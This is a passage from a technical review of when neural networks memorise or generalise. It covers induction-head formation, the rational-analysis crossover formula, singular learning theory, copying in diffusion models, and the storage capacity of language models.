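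To explain when the induction head forms, Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer trained on an unlimited supply of chains. The two steps of the circuit are of little use without each other, so the loss hardly falls at first. Weak patterns in the data start the process. For instance, a random ten-state chain is in the same state as two steps earlier about 10.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance, because some states tend to repeat. This gives the first layer a weak training signal to attend to the previous state. Once both steps are strong enough, the loss drops suddenly. When the researchers removed this pattern from the data, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, as the theory predicted.

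They tested the race directly by scaling down the full transformer's training signal for attention to the previous state, which slowed the learning of that attention but left the network's calculations unchanged. The threshold for learning the induction head roughly doubled, to about 190 chains. With 130 chains, for example, ordinary training should produce the induction head and the slowed training should not. The training environment alone cannot explain the higher threshold, because the data, architecture and loss were the same and only the speed of learning changed.

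In another test, they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence. The threshold rose about tenfold, as expected if memorising and generalising race each other. This result is less conclusive because the network received extra information as well as learning faster.

### When the network runs out of room

Transformers trained on somewhat more than 94 chains learn to count pairs but eventually memorise. Gibson and colleagues estimate that the general method lasts indefinitely only above about 7,000 chains. They could not observe this limit directly, because a transformer that is still counting pairs might switch to memorising if training continued. Instead, they measured how long each transformer counted pairs before its training loss fell below what that strategy can achieve. For K chains, this time grew roughly in proportion to

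1/(7,000 − K)²

Going from 1,000 chains to 4,000 halves the distance to the limit, so the general method should last about four times as long. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains each network memorised, put the limit at about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations.

The researchers attribute this limit to storage, and a rough calculation supports them. The network has about 91,000 weights, based on the dimensions they give, and could hold about 330,000 bits at Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per weight. Each chain has 90 separate probabilities, so the network would have about 39 bits per probability with 94 chains, which is ample, but only about half a bit with 7,000. Lack of storage therefore cannot explain why transformers start to generalise at 94 chains, but it could explain why they stop memorising at several thousand.

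Gibson and colleagues then trained a simplified version of the recognition circuit to find what set the limit. The limit rose roughly exponentially with the number of entries in the average v, up to about 100, and fell tenfold when they removed a layer from the decoder. Adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. Recognising a chain seems to be easier for the network than turning that recognition back into the right table.

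The stripped-down circuit could also generalise when v had at least about 100 numbers, enough to hold a complete table, and there were very many chains. It then learned to estimate pair frequencies and predicted new chains almost as well as counting pairs does. With few chains, the same circuit memorised them, even though v had room for a complete table. Changing only the number of chains changed which solution the circuit learned, contrary to claim C.

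### How memorising slows down copying

*Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) had already reported a race between memorising and generalising in a simpler network. Each item in the task was a random list of 63 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. A prompt contained 100 labelled items, including a copy of the query, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or recall it from training, as on Omniglot. The network memorised the item–label pairs when the training data contained far fewer than about 10,000 of them, and learned to copy when it contained far more.

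Their network had one attention layer followed by ordinary layers. They approximated it with a model in which the attention layer copies, the other layers memorise, and the output adds the two results. Early in training, the copying part follows two equations:

dw/dt = (c/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/N)we^β

Here β is how sharply attention picks out the matching item, w is how much the copied label counts towards the answer, N is the number of items in the prompt, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is c, the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. It is about 0.5 before the network has memorised anything. When the memorising part gives the right labels a probability of 99 per cent, c falls to 0.01 and copying develops about 50 times more slowly.

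If the network memorises every label before copying develops, it has no error left to correct and never learns to copy. If it can't memorise them all perfectly, it eventually learns to copy. The time copying takes to develop depends exponentially on the starting values of w and β, which explains why networks near the threshold tend to end up with one strategy or the other.

Nguyen and Reddy concluded that learning speed, rather than limited capacity, set the threshold in their network, though they say the architecture determines which of the two matters. Gibson and colleagues' two thresholds help reconcile this with explanations based on capacity, because learning speed determines whether the general method appears at all, while capacity probably determines whether it lasts.

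### Thresholds carry over but numbers do not

Each of these experiments found a threshold, but they counted different things and drew the line in different places.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression tasks | 16,384 to 32,768 | More training brings the model closer to ridge regression |
| Kirsch and colleagues | Scrambled picture tasks | At least 8,192 | Examples help on new tasks |
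| Nguyen and Reddy | Item–label pairs | About 10,000 | The network learns to copy |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 94 | The general method appears |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 7,000 | The general method lasts |

Several of the numbers are near 10,000, but there is no reason to think this value is special. An item–label pair takes one bit to memorise if the item is given, while a regression task consists of eight numbers and a Markov chain consists of 90. The regression threshold also resembles Gibson and colleagues' upper threshold more than their lower one, since the smaller transformer generalised only temporarily when trained on fewer tasks.

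Mathematical models simple enough to solve give yet other numbers. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) analyse a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, trained on regression prompts, each with its own task. With D input variables, D(D + 1) weights affect the layer's answers. Its training follows an exact formula and, as in ordinary linear regression, is fastest along the directions in which the training prompts vary most.

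Without weight decay, P prompts can influence at most P directions, and the rest stay at their starting values. With eight variables there are 72 directions, so 72 tasks could be enough to influence them all, but Raventós and colleagues' transformer needed more than 16,000 tasks to pass its threshold. The number of directions also grows with the square of D, while the transformer's threshold grew roughly in proportion to D. Bai and Huang's learner is much less flexible than a transformer and has no separate circuit for recognising stored tasks, which could account for much of the difference.

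How much variety counts as large also depends on the architecture. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) calculates how two learners would perform on the same pool of nonlinear tasks. One expands each input into a large, fixed set of features before applying attention. The other applies attention to the original inputs, then learns a nonlinear function of the result. The paper's formulas come from a statistical physics method that is not fully rigorous, but they closely matched simulations.

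The formulas depend on the number of tasks per feature for the learner with fixed features, and on the number of tasks per input variable for the learner that works on the original inputs. With 30 input variables, the fixed set has 494 features if it includes every term of degree one and two. A pool of 100 tasks therefore provides about three tasks per input variable but only one for every five features. The learner that works on the original inputs usually needed fewer training prompts to reach a low error. The learner with fixed features could do better on tasks from the pool when the pool was small and the learner had enough training.

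## Can one formula predict when memorising wins?

The thresholds found so far range from about 94 Markov chains to more than 16,000 regression tasks, so no single number of tasks marks where memorising stops. A formula that accounts for the tasks, the network and the length of training might still cover all these cases. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. They compare a strategy that has memorised the training tasks with one that works for any task of the same kind, weighing how well each predicts the training data against how complicated it is.

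This approach, called rational analysis, comes from cognitive science. It explains a learner's behaviour as the best response to its environment, given the learner's limits. The formula therefore needs no information about the network's weights or circuits.

### From two assumptions to a formula

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses, here the memorising and the generalising strategy. The log odds after seeing the data equal the log odds beforehand plus the difference between the data's log-probabilities under the two hypotheses.

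A strategy's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct answer. Let ΔL be the generalising strategy's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising strategy's. Each example then adds ΔL, on average, to the log-odds in favour of memorising.

A network learns less from each example than an ideal learner would. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that the network's loss falls along a power law, L(N) = L(∞) + A/N^α, where N is the number of training steps, A is a constant and α is between 0 and 1. The sum of A/n^α over N steps grows as N^(1−α), so they count N steps as γN^(1−α) examples' worth of evidence, where γ is another constant. With α = 0.5, quadrupling the training only doubles the evidence.

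They also assume that networks favour simple solutions. They make a strategy's starting probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the strategy. With β = 1, every extra bit halves the probability. A smaller β penalises length less.

Combining the two assumptions gives the log-odds of memorising against generalising, for N steps of training on D different tasks:

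η = γN^(1−α)ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

The last term is shorthand for ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), the difference between the two complexity penalties. The network's output should then be a mixture, with a share 1/(1 + e^(−η)) from the memorising strategy and the rest from the generalising one. The shares are equal when η = 0, which happens at

N\* = [ΔK^β/(γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The derivation is loose in how it gets the effective number of examples. Wurgaft and colleagues divide the accumulated fall in loss by the loss of the strategy they are scoring. Taken literally, this would give both strategies the same total, so the evidence would cancel out. The formula works because they instead use a single γ for both strategies and estimate it from experiments, which makes the evidence term partly an empirical rule.

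### A million steps or sixteen million

With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.01 and a complexity term of 10, the crossover N\* is (10/0.01)², or one million steps.

| Training steps | Evidence for memorising | Log-odds η | Share of memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 810,000 | 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1,210,000 | 11 | 1 | 73% |
| 2,250,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

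The complexity term stays constant during training, so it dominates early and the network generalises. The evidence keeps growing until memorising takes over. The formula reproduces what researchers saw on Omniglot and in regression, where a general method faded as training continued.

A richer pool of tasks delays the crossover in two ways. It takes more bits to store, and it covers the possible tasks more densely, so knowing which ones are in the pool improves predictions less. If the complexity term doubles to 20 and ΔL halves to 0.005, the crossover moves to (20/0.005)², or 16 million steps. With α = 0, when every example counts in full, the same change would move the crossover from 1,000 to 4,000 steps.

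A network that follows the formula and trains for five million steps would therefore memorise the first pool and generalise from the second, contrary to claim C.

### Three tasks and three fitted numbers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on small transformers with three kinds of task, using pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and usually 100,000 training steps.

- **Balls and urns.** Each urn holds several kinds of ball in its own proportions, and the network predicts the next draw from a sequence of earlier ones. It can compare the draws with the urns it has stored, or count how often each kind has appeared.
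- **Linear regression.** As in Raventós and colleagues' experiments, the network can choose among stored tasks or fit a line to the examples.
- **Classification.** The prompt shows noisy copies of labelled items, and the network labels another noisy copy of one of them. It can recall the label from training or copy it from the closest match in the prompt.

To measure which strategy a network was using, they compared its answers with those of the two ideal strategies. If d_gen and d_mem are the network's distances from the generalising and memorising answers, and d is the distance between those two sets of answers, the relative distance is

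½ × [(d_gen − d_mem)/d + 1]

It is 0 for a network that matches the generalising strategy and 1 for one that matches the memorising strategy.

The researchers estimated ΔL and K directly from the two ideal strategies and fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' answers. They fitted the formula on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks and tested it on the rest. It matched the networks closely on both sets. Across all their experiments, the formula accounted on average for 97 per cent of the variance in the regression answers. The share of memorising it predicted had a correlation with the relative distance of 0.98 or 0.99 in each kind of task. An earlier method, which fitted a separate mixture for every combination, would have needed more than 900 fitted numbers instead of three.

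The formula's success on held-out combinations is less surprising because they came from the same grid as the fitted ones, and predicting a combination from its neighbours is easier than predicting a new kind of task or a much longer run. The three numbers must also be refitted whenever the task, the prompt length or the network changes. The formula does not apply at the very start of training, before the network has learned anything resembling either strategy, so the researchers used a rule of thumb to choose where it begins to apply for each kind of task.

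The formula implies that the crossover time should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. In a harder test with longer runs, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 urns for two million steps and on 512 urns for ten million, gradually reducing the size of the updates. The crossover time did grow faster than proportionally, but the last two crossovers came later than predicted.

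### What wider networks change

Wurgaft and colleagues also widened the part of the transformer that processes each position separately. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width, so the researchers suggest that larger models penalise complexity less.

A small change in β can move the crossover a long way. Suppose memorising takes 10,000 bits and generalising takes 4,000 (again invented figures). The complexity term is about 25 when β = 0.5 but only 1.4 when β = 0.25. With α, γ and ΔL as in the first example, the crossover moves from about 6.5 million steps to about 20,000.

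The formula did not predict this effect of width. The researchers found it by refitting β to each network's behaviour, and the formula does not explain why β falls. On Omniglot, Singh and colleagues had found that wider transformers kept in-context learning for longer, so the direction of the effect may depend on the task.

### File size as a measure of complexity

No program can compute K exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimated it. They wrote each strategy in Python, added any stored data it needs, such as the table of urns, and compressed the result with each of four standard file compressors. They used the size of the smallest file as the estimate.

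The formula measures a strategy's complexity by the size of a compressed Python file, which may not reflect how simple the strategy is for a transformer. In three classification experiments with few items, the two strategies had files of about the same size and predicted about equally well, so the formula gave neither a clear advantage. The transformers nevertheless strongly favoured memorising, apparently because storing a few items is much simpler for them than copying from the prompt. The researchers multiplied the generalising strategy's size by five in these three cases, which improved the fit, but the formula still predicted too little memorising at some low task diversities. They acknowledge that a measure based on the architecture would be better.

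If ΔL is above zero, the formula also predicts that the share of memorising will eventually approach 100 per cent. In many runs with updates of constant size, the share levelled off well below that, a mismatch unrelated to file size. Shrinking the updates over time brought some networks closer to the prediction, but the effect depended on other details of training. In regression, it worked when the updates took 500 steps to build up to full size at the start of training and failed when they took 5,000. The formula has no term for such details, and no values of α, β and γ within its assumptions can make the share level off early.

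The formula also compares only two strategies. Wurgaft and colleagues expect it could be extended to the four in the Markov-chain experiments, but have not done this.

### Similar trade-offs from other premises

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights behave alike. After n examples, the log-odds in favour of memorising are approximately

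nΔL − Δλ·log n

where Δλ is the extra complexity of the memorising solution. The measure of complexity, λ, is the local learning coefficient, which works like a count of the weights that matter. To estimate it, researchers disturb a trained network's weights slightly and record how much the loss rises. If many disturbances leave the loss low, the solution is simple.

Both formulas predict the simpler strategy at first and the more accurate one later, but they give different timings for the switch. With ΔL = 0.01 and Δλ = 10, Carroll and colleagues' version crosses over at about 9,100 examples. Halving ΔL and doubling Δλ moves the crossover to about 43,000, less than five times later, compared with a factor of 16 in the earlier calculation. Evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity therefore does not necessarily support every detail of Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

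Carroll and colleagues measured λ in two-layer transformers trained on regression. It rose with the number of tasks the networks had memorised. It passed the λ of networks using ridge regression at around the pool sizes where generalising began to appear and then fade. Their explanation depends on this pattern. However, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks had not fully memorised the tasks. They could not measure the complexity of memorising a large pool, because no network ended up memorising one. Their theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, and they apply it to ordinary training only by analogy.

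*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) analyses the training loss of a transformer that predicts each item in a prompt from the earlier ones. Summed over the prompt, this loss equals the number of bits needed to send the prompt, the same cumulative measure that Ku and colleagues used for learning difficulty. The total is low only if the transformer predicts well after a few examples, which favours simple explanations of the prompt. Training on this loss therefore reduces both the errors and the complexity of what the transformer infers from its prompt.

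Elmoznino and colleagues measure the complexity of the explanation inferred from one prompt, while Wurgaft and colleagues' K includes everything stored in the weights. The difference matters because a transformer that has memorised every training task can also encode prompts from those tasks in very few bits. Elmoznino and colleagues note that a short code is informative only if the learner is simple, and they rely on a wide range of tasks to keep the learner from memorising. Their account helps explain why learning from the prompt can generalise, but it does not predict when, or at what number of tasks, memorising takes over.

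None of these accounts covers grokking in its basic form. In modular addition, the table and the rule both fit the training set, so ΔL is about zero. If the rule is also simpler, Wurgaft and colleagues' formula favours it from the start, yet many networks memorise first. Carroll and colleagues say that the main terms of their formula cannot describe a change to a simpler solution either, although smaller terms they left out might. Explanations based on how much weight each circuit needs and how fast it forms handle this case better.

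### Does memorising always come back?

For any finite pool of tasks, ΔL is above zero, if only slightly. Since N^(1−α) grows without limit, the evidence must eventually exceed any fixed complexity term. The formula therefore predicts that memorising will eventually replace even a general method that seems permanent, though the crossover may lie far beyond any practical training run.

Raventós and colleagues had concluded otherwise, because training on more prompts brought their transformers closer to ridge regression once the pool of tasks was large enough. Their smaller transformers turned back towards memorising after a delay that grew regularly with the size of the pool. By that pattern, the networks trained on more than 1,024 tasks should have turned back within two million steps, but they had not. The researchers took this break as evidence of a real change in how the networks learn.

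They also compared networks trained on limited pools of tasks with one trained on unlimited tasks, by measuring the training loss at points between the two sets of weights. Networks trained on large pools lay in the same low-loss region as the network trained on unlimited tasks, but a large rise in loss separated it from networks trained on pools of fewer than 8,192 tasks.

Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the distance from ridge regression alone is misleading. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both strategies, but approached the memorising one faster. For example, suppose the two strategies' answers are 100 units apart. A network's distance from the generalising answers falls from 51 to 14, and its distance from the memorising answers falls from 131 to 74. Its relative distance then doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. When the distances are mean squared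 errors, as in these runs, the relative distance is exactly how far the network's answers lie along the line from the generalising strategy to the memorising one, so the movement towards memorising is real.

The networks may not end up memorising. Other runs levelled off before reaching that point, and pools of 256 and 512 tasks are far smaller than the 32,768 at which Raventós and colleagues saw lasting generalisation. The reply shows that a network can drift towards memorising while also getting closer to ridge regression. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to measure relative distance in Raventós and colleagues' networks and train them for much longer.

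A tight enough storage limit would make generalising permanent. The formula uses the loss of a perfect memorising strategy, but a network can only use the version it has room to store. If that version predicts the training tasks worse than the general method does, ΔL is negative, and more training favours generalising even more. Gibson and colleagues proposed such a limit for Markov chains.

Limited storage is a less convincing explanation for why Carroll and colleagues' regression networks stopped returning to memorising at a few hundred tasks. A pool of 256 tasks contains only 2,048 numbers, and the network had 2.65 million weights, although it also needed weights to identify and use the right task. Carroll and colleagues reach no firm conclusion. They do not rule out a storage limit, but they also consider that training may have been too short, that networks may become less able to change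 as training goes on, or that training may not follow the Bayesian trade-off.

### The best strategy or the early lead

Wurgaft and colleagues' formula compares strategies by their final loss and complexity. In Gibson and colleagues' race between circuits, an early lead can decide the outcome instead. Gautam Reddy is an author of both papers, and Wurgaft and colleagues say theirs is a high-level description that still needs a mechanistic explanation. But the two explanations sometimes predict different outcomes.

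Near a crossover, the formula implies that every network should blend the two strategies' answers. Near Gibson and colleagues' lower threshold, however, networks mostly settled on one strategy or the other. A share of 50 per cent could instead mean that half of the networks choose each strategy, but that is a different theory from the one Wurgaft and colleagues tested.

Gibson and colleagues found a higher threshold when they slowed the learning of the general circuit, which is even harder to reconcile with the formula. The change did not affect either strategy's final loss or program length, so with α, β and γ fixed, the formula predicts no shift. A defender could reply that the starting probabilities are meant to include everything about the learner, so a strategy that is slow to learn should start with a lower probability. This would make the theory fit the result, but the theory would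 lose its ability to predict, because researchers would have to measure the effect of learning speed before putting it into the formula.

Wurgaft and colleagues, however, point out that explanations based on one circuit may not carry over to other tasks. Their urn networks had a single layer and never formed the two-step circuit that Gibson and colleagues studied, yet the networks' general method also faded. There could still be a race between other circuits, but the formula describes the fading without identifying them.

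A direct test would combine the two methods. Researchers could fit α, β and γ to ordinary runs, keep those values fixed, and then slow the learning of one strategy without changing what the network computes. If the final strategies alone decide the outcome, the crossover should not move. If learning speed matters only early on, the slowed and ordinary networks should differ at first and then converge. If an early lead decides the outcome, they should still differ even after training far beyond the predicted crossover.

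Another way to test the formula is to train two networks from different starting points. One would first learn the general method from unlimited tasks while the other memorised a fixed pool, and both would then train on that pool for a very long time. The formula implies that they should end up with the same mixture. Varma and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because arithmetic networks that already had the rule kept it with about half as many examples as new networks needed to learn it.

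## Do the same dependences hold in image generators and language models?

In regression and on Omniglot, small transformers often learned a general method first, then switched to memorising as training continued. Image generators can go through the same change on real photographs. Many of them are diffusion models. Training adds random noise to each picture, from a faint grain to enough to hide the picture completely, and the network learns to recover the original. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps.

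### The lowest training loss produces only copies

A noisy picture could have come from many clean ones. The guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of all of them, each weighted by how likely it is to have produced the noisy picture. The training loss treats the n training pictures x₁, x₂, …, x_n as the only pictures that exist. For a noisy picture y and noise with standard deviation σ, the guess with the lowest training loss is therefore

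s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s_nx_n

where each share sᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) and the shares add up to 1. The memorising predictor for regression averages its stored tasks in the same way.

Suppose a picture has only one pixel, the training set contains two pictures with brightness −1 and 1, and the noisy pixel has brightness 0.4. The last column of the table shows what the best guess would be if real pictures were equally likely to have any brightness from −1 to 1.

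| Noise σ | Guess with the lowest training loss | Best guess for real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

With a lot of noise, the first guess blends the two training pictures. As the noise disappears, the guess moves towards the nearer picture and ends as a copy of it. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model with the lowest possible training loss always reproduces its training pictures, unless their number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A diffusion model can therefore generalise only if something keeps it from reaching that minimum.

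Classifiers do not have this problem, because their training loss depends only on their answers for the training pictures, and a network that gets all of those right can still do well on other pictures. In a diffusion model, the noise spreads every training picture over the whole space of possible inputs, so the training loss is lowest for one particular answer to each input.

### Copying starts later with more pictures

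Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. At intervals they generated 10,000 pictures and measured their quality by comparing them statistically with real photographs. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

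With a network of four million weights, quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs the training set contained. Copying began much later in large sets, after about 300 steps per photograph. These two figures imply the following windows for stopping:

| Training photographs | Good pictures from about | Copies from about |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
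| 1,000 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 steps | 3,000,000 steps |

A network trained on 1,000 photographs produces good new pictures if training stops at 200,000 steps. With only 200 photographs, the network starts copying them before its pictures are good, so no stopping time gives pictures that are both good and new.

Repetition alone does not explain why copying begins later with larger training sets. Each step used up to 512 photographs, and copying began after 300 steps per photograph, so the network had by then seen each one about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the set. Copying could therefore have depended on the number of viewings. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that the network saw each photograph once per step. Copying still began later with larger sets, after more viewings of each photograph.

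*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) gives a simpler reason for the delay. To copy a training picture, a network has to learn a local correction that pulls slightly noisy versions of that picture back towards it. Only those noisy versions help it learn the correction, and with n training pictures they make up 1/n of the data. The training signal for each correction is therefore proportional to 1/n, and the time to learn it is proportional to n. Every picture helps the network learn the features they all share, such as the layout of a face, so the time to learn those does not depend on n.

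For kernel methods, Favero and colleagues derived a lower bound on the copying time proportional to n/σ^ν, where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the smoothness of the kernel. Halving the noise doubles the bound if ν is 1 and quadruples it if ν is 2. Copying takes longer at low noise because it requires accurate corrections there, and those are the slowest to learn. The bound does not strictly apply to networks that learn their own features, but the researchers found the same pattern in experiments with small networks of that kind.

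Much larger models showed the same dependence on dataset size. For networks with about 500 million weights, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 pictures from CIFAR-10, the training time before copying began was roughly proportional to the number of pictures. By the end of training, copies made up 1 per cent of the output for the largest set and 100 per cent for the smaller ones. When training on the largest set was stopped at the onset of copying, the network made no copies and its pictures were at their best. In a text diffusion model with 165 million weights, which learned to fill in missing characters in 256-character passages, copying also began later in proportion to the number of passages.

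Favero and colleagues also tested whether the early pictures come from a general rule. They trained two networks on separate sets of 2,048 faces, with no photograph in common, and had both generate pictures from the same starting noise. Before copying began, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which would be unlikely if each were blending its own stored photographs. Later the faces diverged as each network's output moved towards its own training set.

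All these researchers varied the size of the training set while keeping the network and training method the same, so their results are good evidence against claim C, that a learner's preference is the same whatever the data. After the same number of steps, a network may copy if it has few pictures and generalise if it has many. The learner matters too, since Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling a network's width halved both the time to good pictures and the time to copying. The safe window therefore came earlier in wider networks, but it existed for about the same training sets.

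With enough pictures, the network should never start copying, because it has too few weights to express all the corrections. Bonnaire and colleagues call this architectural regularisation. With 32,768 photographs, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, but they trained only networks with 1 million to 16 million weights, so they could not determine how the limit depends on network size.

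### Stopping early does not supply missing rules

A network that stops training before it starts copying may not have learned everything about its data. It is hard to tell what a network has missed in photographs, so Favero and colleagues used strings from an artificial grammar. Each string starts as one symbol, which expands into two symbols. Each of those expands into two more, and so on. Every symbol has m possible expansions, and there are v symbols at each level. Levels are counted from the bottom, where the rules govern neighbouring letters.

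Earlier work by the same group had found that a diffusion model needs about

v × m^(k+1)

training strings to learn the rules up to level k. With 16 symbols, four expansions and three levels, learning the whole grammar takes about 4,096 strings, although the grammar can produce 262,144. A network trained on 16,384 strings learned to write new, mostly correct strings before it began to copy. A network trained on 256 wrote correct strings only when it was copying them.

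Between these two cases, a network learns part of the grammar. In a grammar with five levels and three expansions, the formula gives the following requirements:

| Rules up to level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training strings needed | 144 | 432 | 1,296 | 3,888 | 11,664 |

Favero and colleagues trained a network on 1,024 of these strings. As the formula predicts, it learned the lowest two levels before it began copying, so its strings were correct locally but not as a whole. Errors at the top two levels fell only once it was copying. Two networks trained on separate sets of strings again gave similar outputs until copying began. Such agreement therefore shows that the networks have learned something general, though they may not have learned every level.

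More training examples therefore delay copying in a diffusion model and let it learn rules that it could not learn from a smaller set. The second effect resembles the critical dataset size in arithmetic, but in diffusion models it also matters when training stops, because a network that has learned the rules still copies eventually if it has enough capacity.

### When spare capacity does harm

A large linear regression model can fit every noisy answer in its training data and still predict well, because it can spread the corrections for noise across many parameters, changing each only slightly. Diffusion models also learn by minimising squared error, yet large ones copy their training pictures. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* attributes the difference to the number of noisy versions of each picture used in training.

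*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* uses a fixed number, m, of noisy versions of each picture. It derives the exact losses for a simplified network with random, fixed features, and also trains image networks of 29,000 to 240 million weights on CelebA. When m is 1, the simplified network behaves as in ordinary regression, and its test loss falls lower after the interpolation peak than before it. When m is 2, the largest networks already do worse.

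A large network trained on several noisy versions of each picture can average out the noise between them. This averaging makes overfitting harmless in regression, but in an image generator it yields the weighted average of training pictures that produces copies. The network is fitting the training set more and more smoothly, not pictures in general.

In the simplified network, test loss starts to rise when there are about as many hidden units as pictures, and peaks at about m times that number, where m is the number of noisy versions of each picture. In the image networks, test loss peaked when the number of weights was roughly the number of pictures times m times the number of pixels. For 2,048 pictures of 1,024 pixels with eight noisy versions each, that is about 17 million weights. Ordinary training adds fresh noise each time a picture comes up, which gives about 2,000 versions of each.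 The same rule would put the peak at about four billion weights. A typical diffusion model would therefore be below the peak, in the range where test loss rises with network size.

Past the peak, test loss falls a little but stays above its earlier minimum. Part of this error is variance, how much the answer changes from one training set to another, and the rest is bias, how far the average answer is from the truth. Variance falls beyond the peak, as it does in regression. Bias starts to grow before the peak and ends up high, because each large network approaches the solution that copies its own training set.

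For these models, claim B, that more memorisation means worse performance on new data, is true if training runs to the end. When the researchers instead stopped each image network at its lowest test loss, the peak disappeared and test loss fell steadily as networks grew. Every large network stopped this way had a lower test loss than any small one trained to the end. But picture quality still got worse over a range of sizes, which suggests that the step with the lowest test loss isn't always the best place to stop. The experiments used only one collection of photographs and networks much smaller than the leading image generators.

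### More classes can mean more copying

In the experiments on task diversity, a larger variety of tasks favoured the general method. Pu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate 3D objects, such as lamps and chairs, from written descriptions, and found that a different kind of variety had the opposite effect (*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation*).

To measure memorising, they found the distance from each generated shape to its nearest training shape, and did the same for real shapes held out of training. They then ranked all these distances together. The score is negative if generated shapes are usually closer to the training set than the held-out ones are, and a more negative score means more memorising. Because a model can avoid copying by producing bad shapes, they compared scores only between models of similar quality.

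Pu and colleagues trained models on sets of equal size drawn from the 16, 32, 64 or 100 most common classes of object. The models memorised moderately more as the number of classes increased. An earlier study of CIFAR-10 had reported that more diverse pictures reduced memorising. Pu and colleagues point out that that study used at most 2,000 pictures from a data set with little variety.

In a set of fixed size, going from 16 classes to 100 leaves each class with about a sixth as many examples on average. This probably explains at least part of the result, since Feldman's theory predicts more memorising when each kind of example is rarer. Models also memorised more when the descriptions were more detailed, whether the prompts were paragraphs instead of phrases or the labels divided the same objects into 16 classes instead of six. Fewer training shapes match a detailed description, so it is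 easier to associate the description with one of them.

The regression tasks also differed from one another, but one method solved them all, so each new task gave more practice with that method. A hundred classes of object have less in common. Learning to draw lamps probably helps little with drawing rabbits, so each new class adds material to learn and leaves fewer examples of the other classes.

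Variety that follows a shared rule can still reduce memorising. Pu and colleagues rotated each training shape by a random multiple of 90 degrees, which made the set more varied without adding shapes. The memorisation score improved from −3.12 to −1.66 at similar quality, though training took 350,000 steps instead of 200,000. This fits the explanation, since rotation works the same way for a chair as for a car, but they did not test that explanation.

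In these controlled experiments, the researchers changed the data and kept the model's design the same. The weak point is the distance measure, which compares outlines from ten viewpoints and can miss a copy or find one where there is none. The researchers also generated shapes from descriptions in the training set, which may make models look more prone to copying than they would with new descriptions.

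### How much a language model can store

Most language models predict the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it, rather than using diffusion. They also train on so much text that their capacity is a tighter limit than in most of the experiments on pictures.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains 11 bits, so a sequence contains 704. The number of bits a model has stored is 704 minus the number required to encode the sequence using the model's predictions. For example, if a model gives every correct token a probability of one half, the encoding takes one bit per token, or 64 in all, so the model has stored 640 bits of the sequence.

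The models stored small training sets completely. With larger sets, the amount they stored levelled off at a limit that depended on model size. A model with 6.86 million weights stored at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Models trained with 16-bit numbers stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight. Using 32-bit numbers raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision stored no data. These figures are lower bounds, because better training might fit more into the same weights.

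At 3.6 bits per weight, a language model with eight billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. One such model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for every bit of storage. If storing ordinary text took three bits per token beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies (an invented figure), the model could hold fewer than ten billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of its training data, and would have no room left for the general knowledge itself. The capacity figure is extrapolated from models with at most 20 million weights, but even if the true capacity were ten times higher, most of the text would not fit.

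Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text after carefully removing duplicates. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's performance on new text got worse. Once the text contained more information than the model could hold, performance improved quickly. This is double descent again, with the amount of data changing instead of the size of the model. Morris and colleagues call the improvement grokking in their abstract, but it comes from adding data rather than training longer on the same examples.

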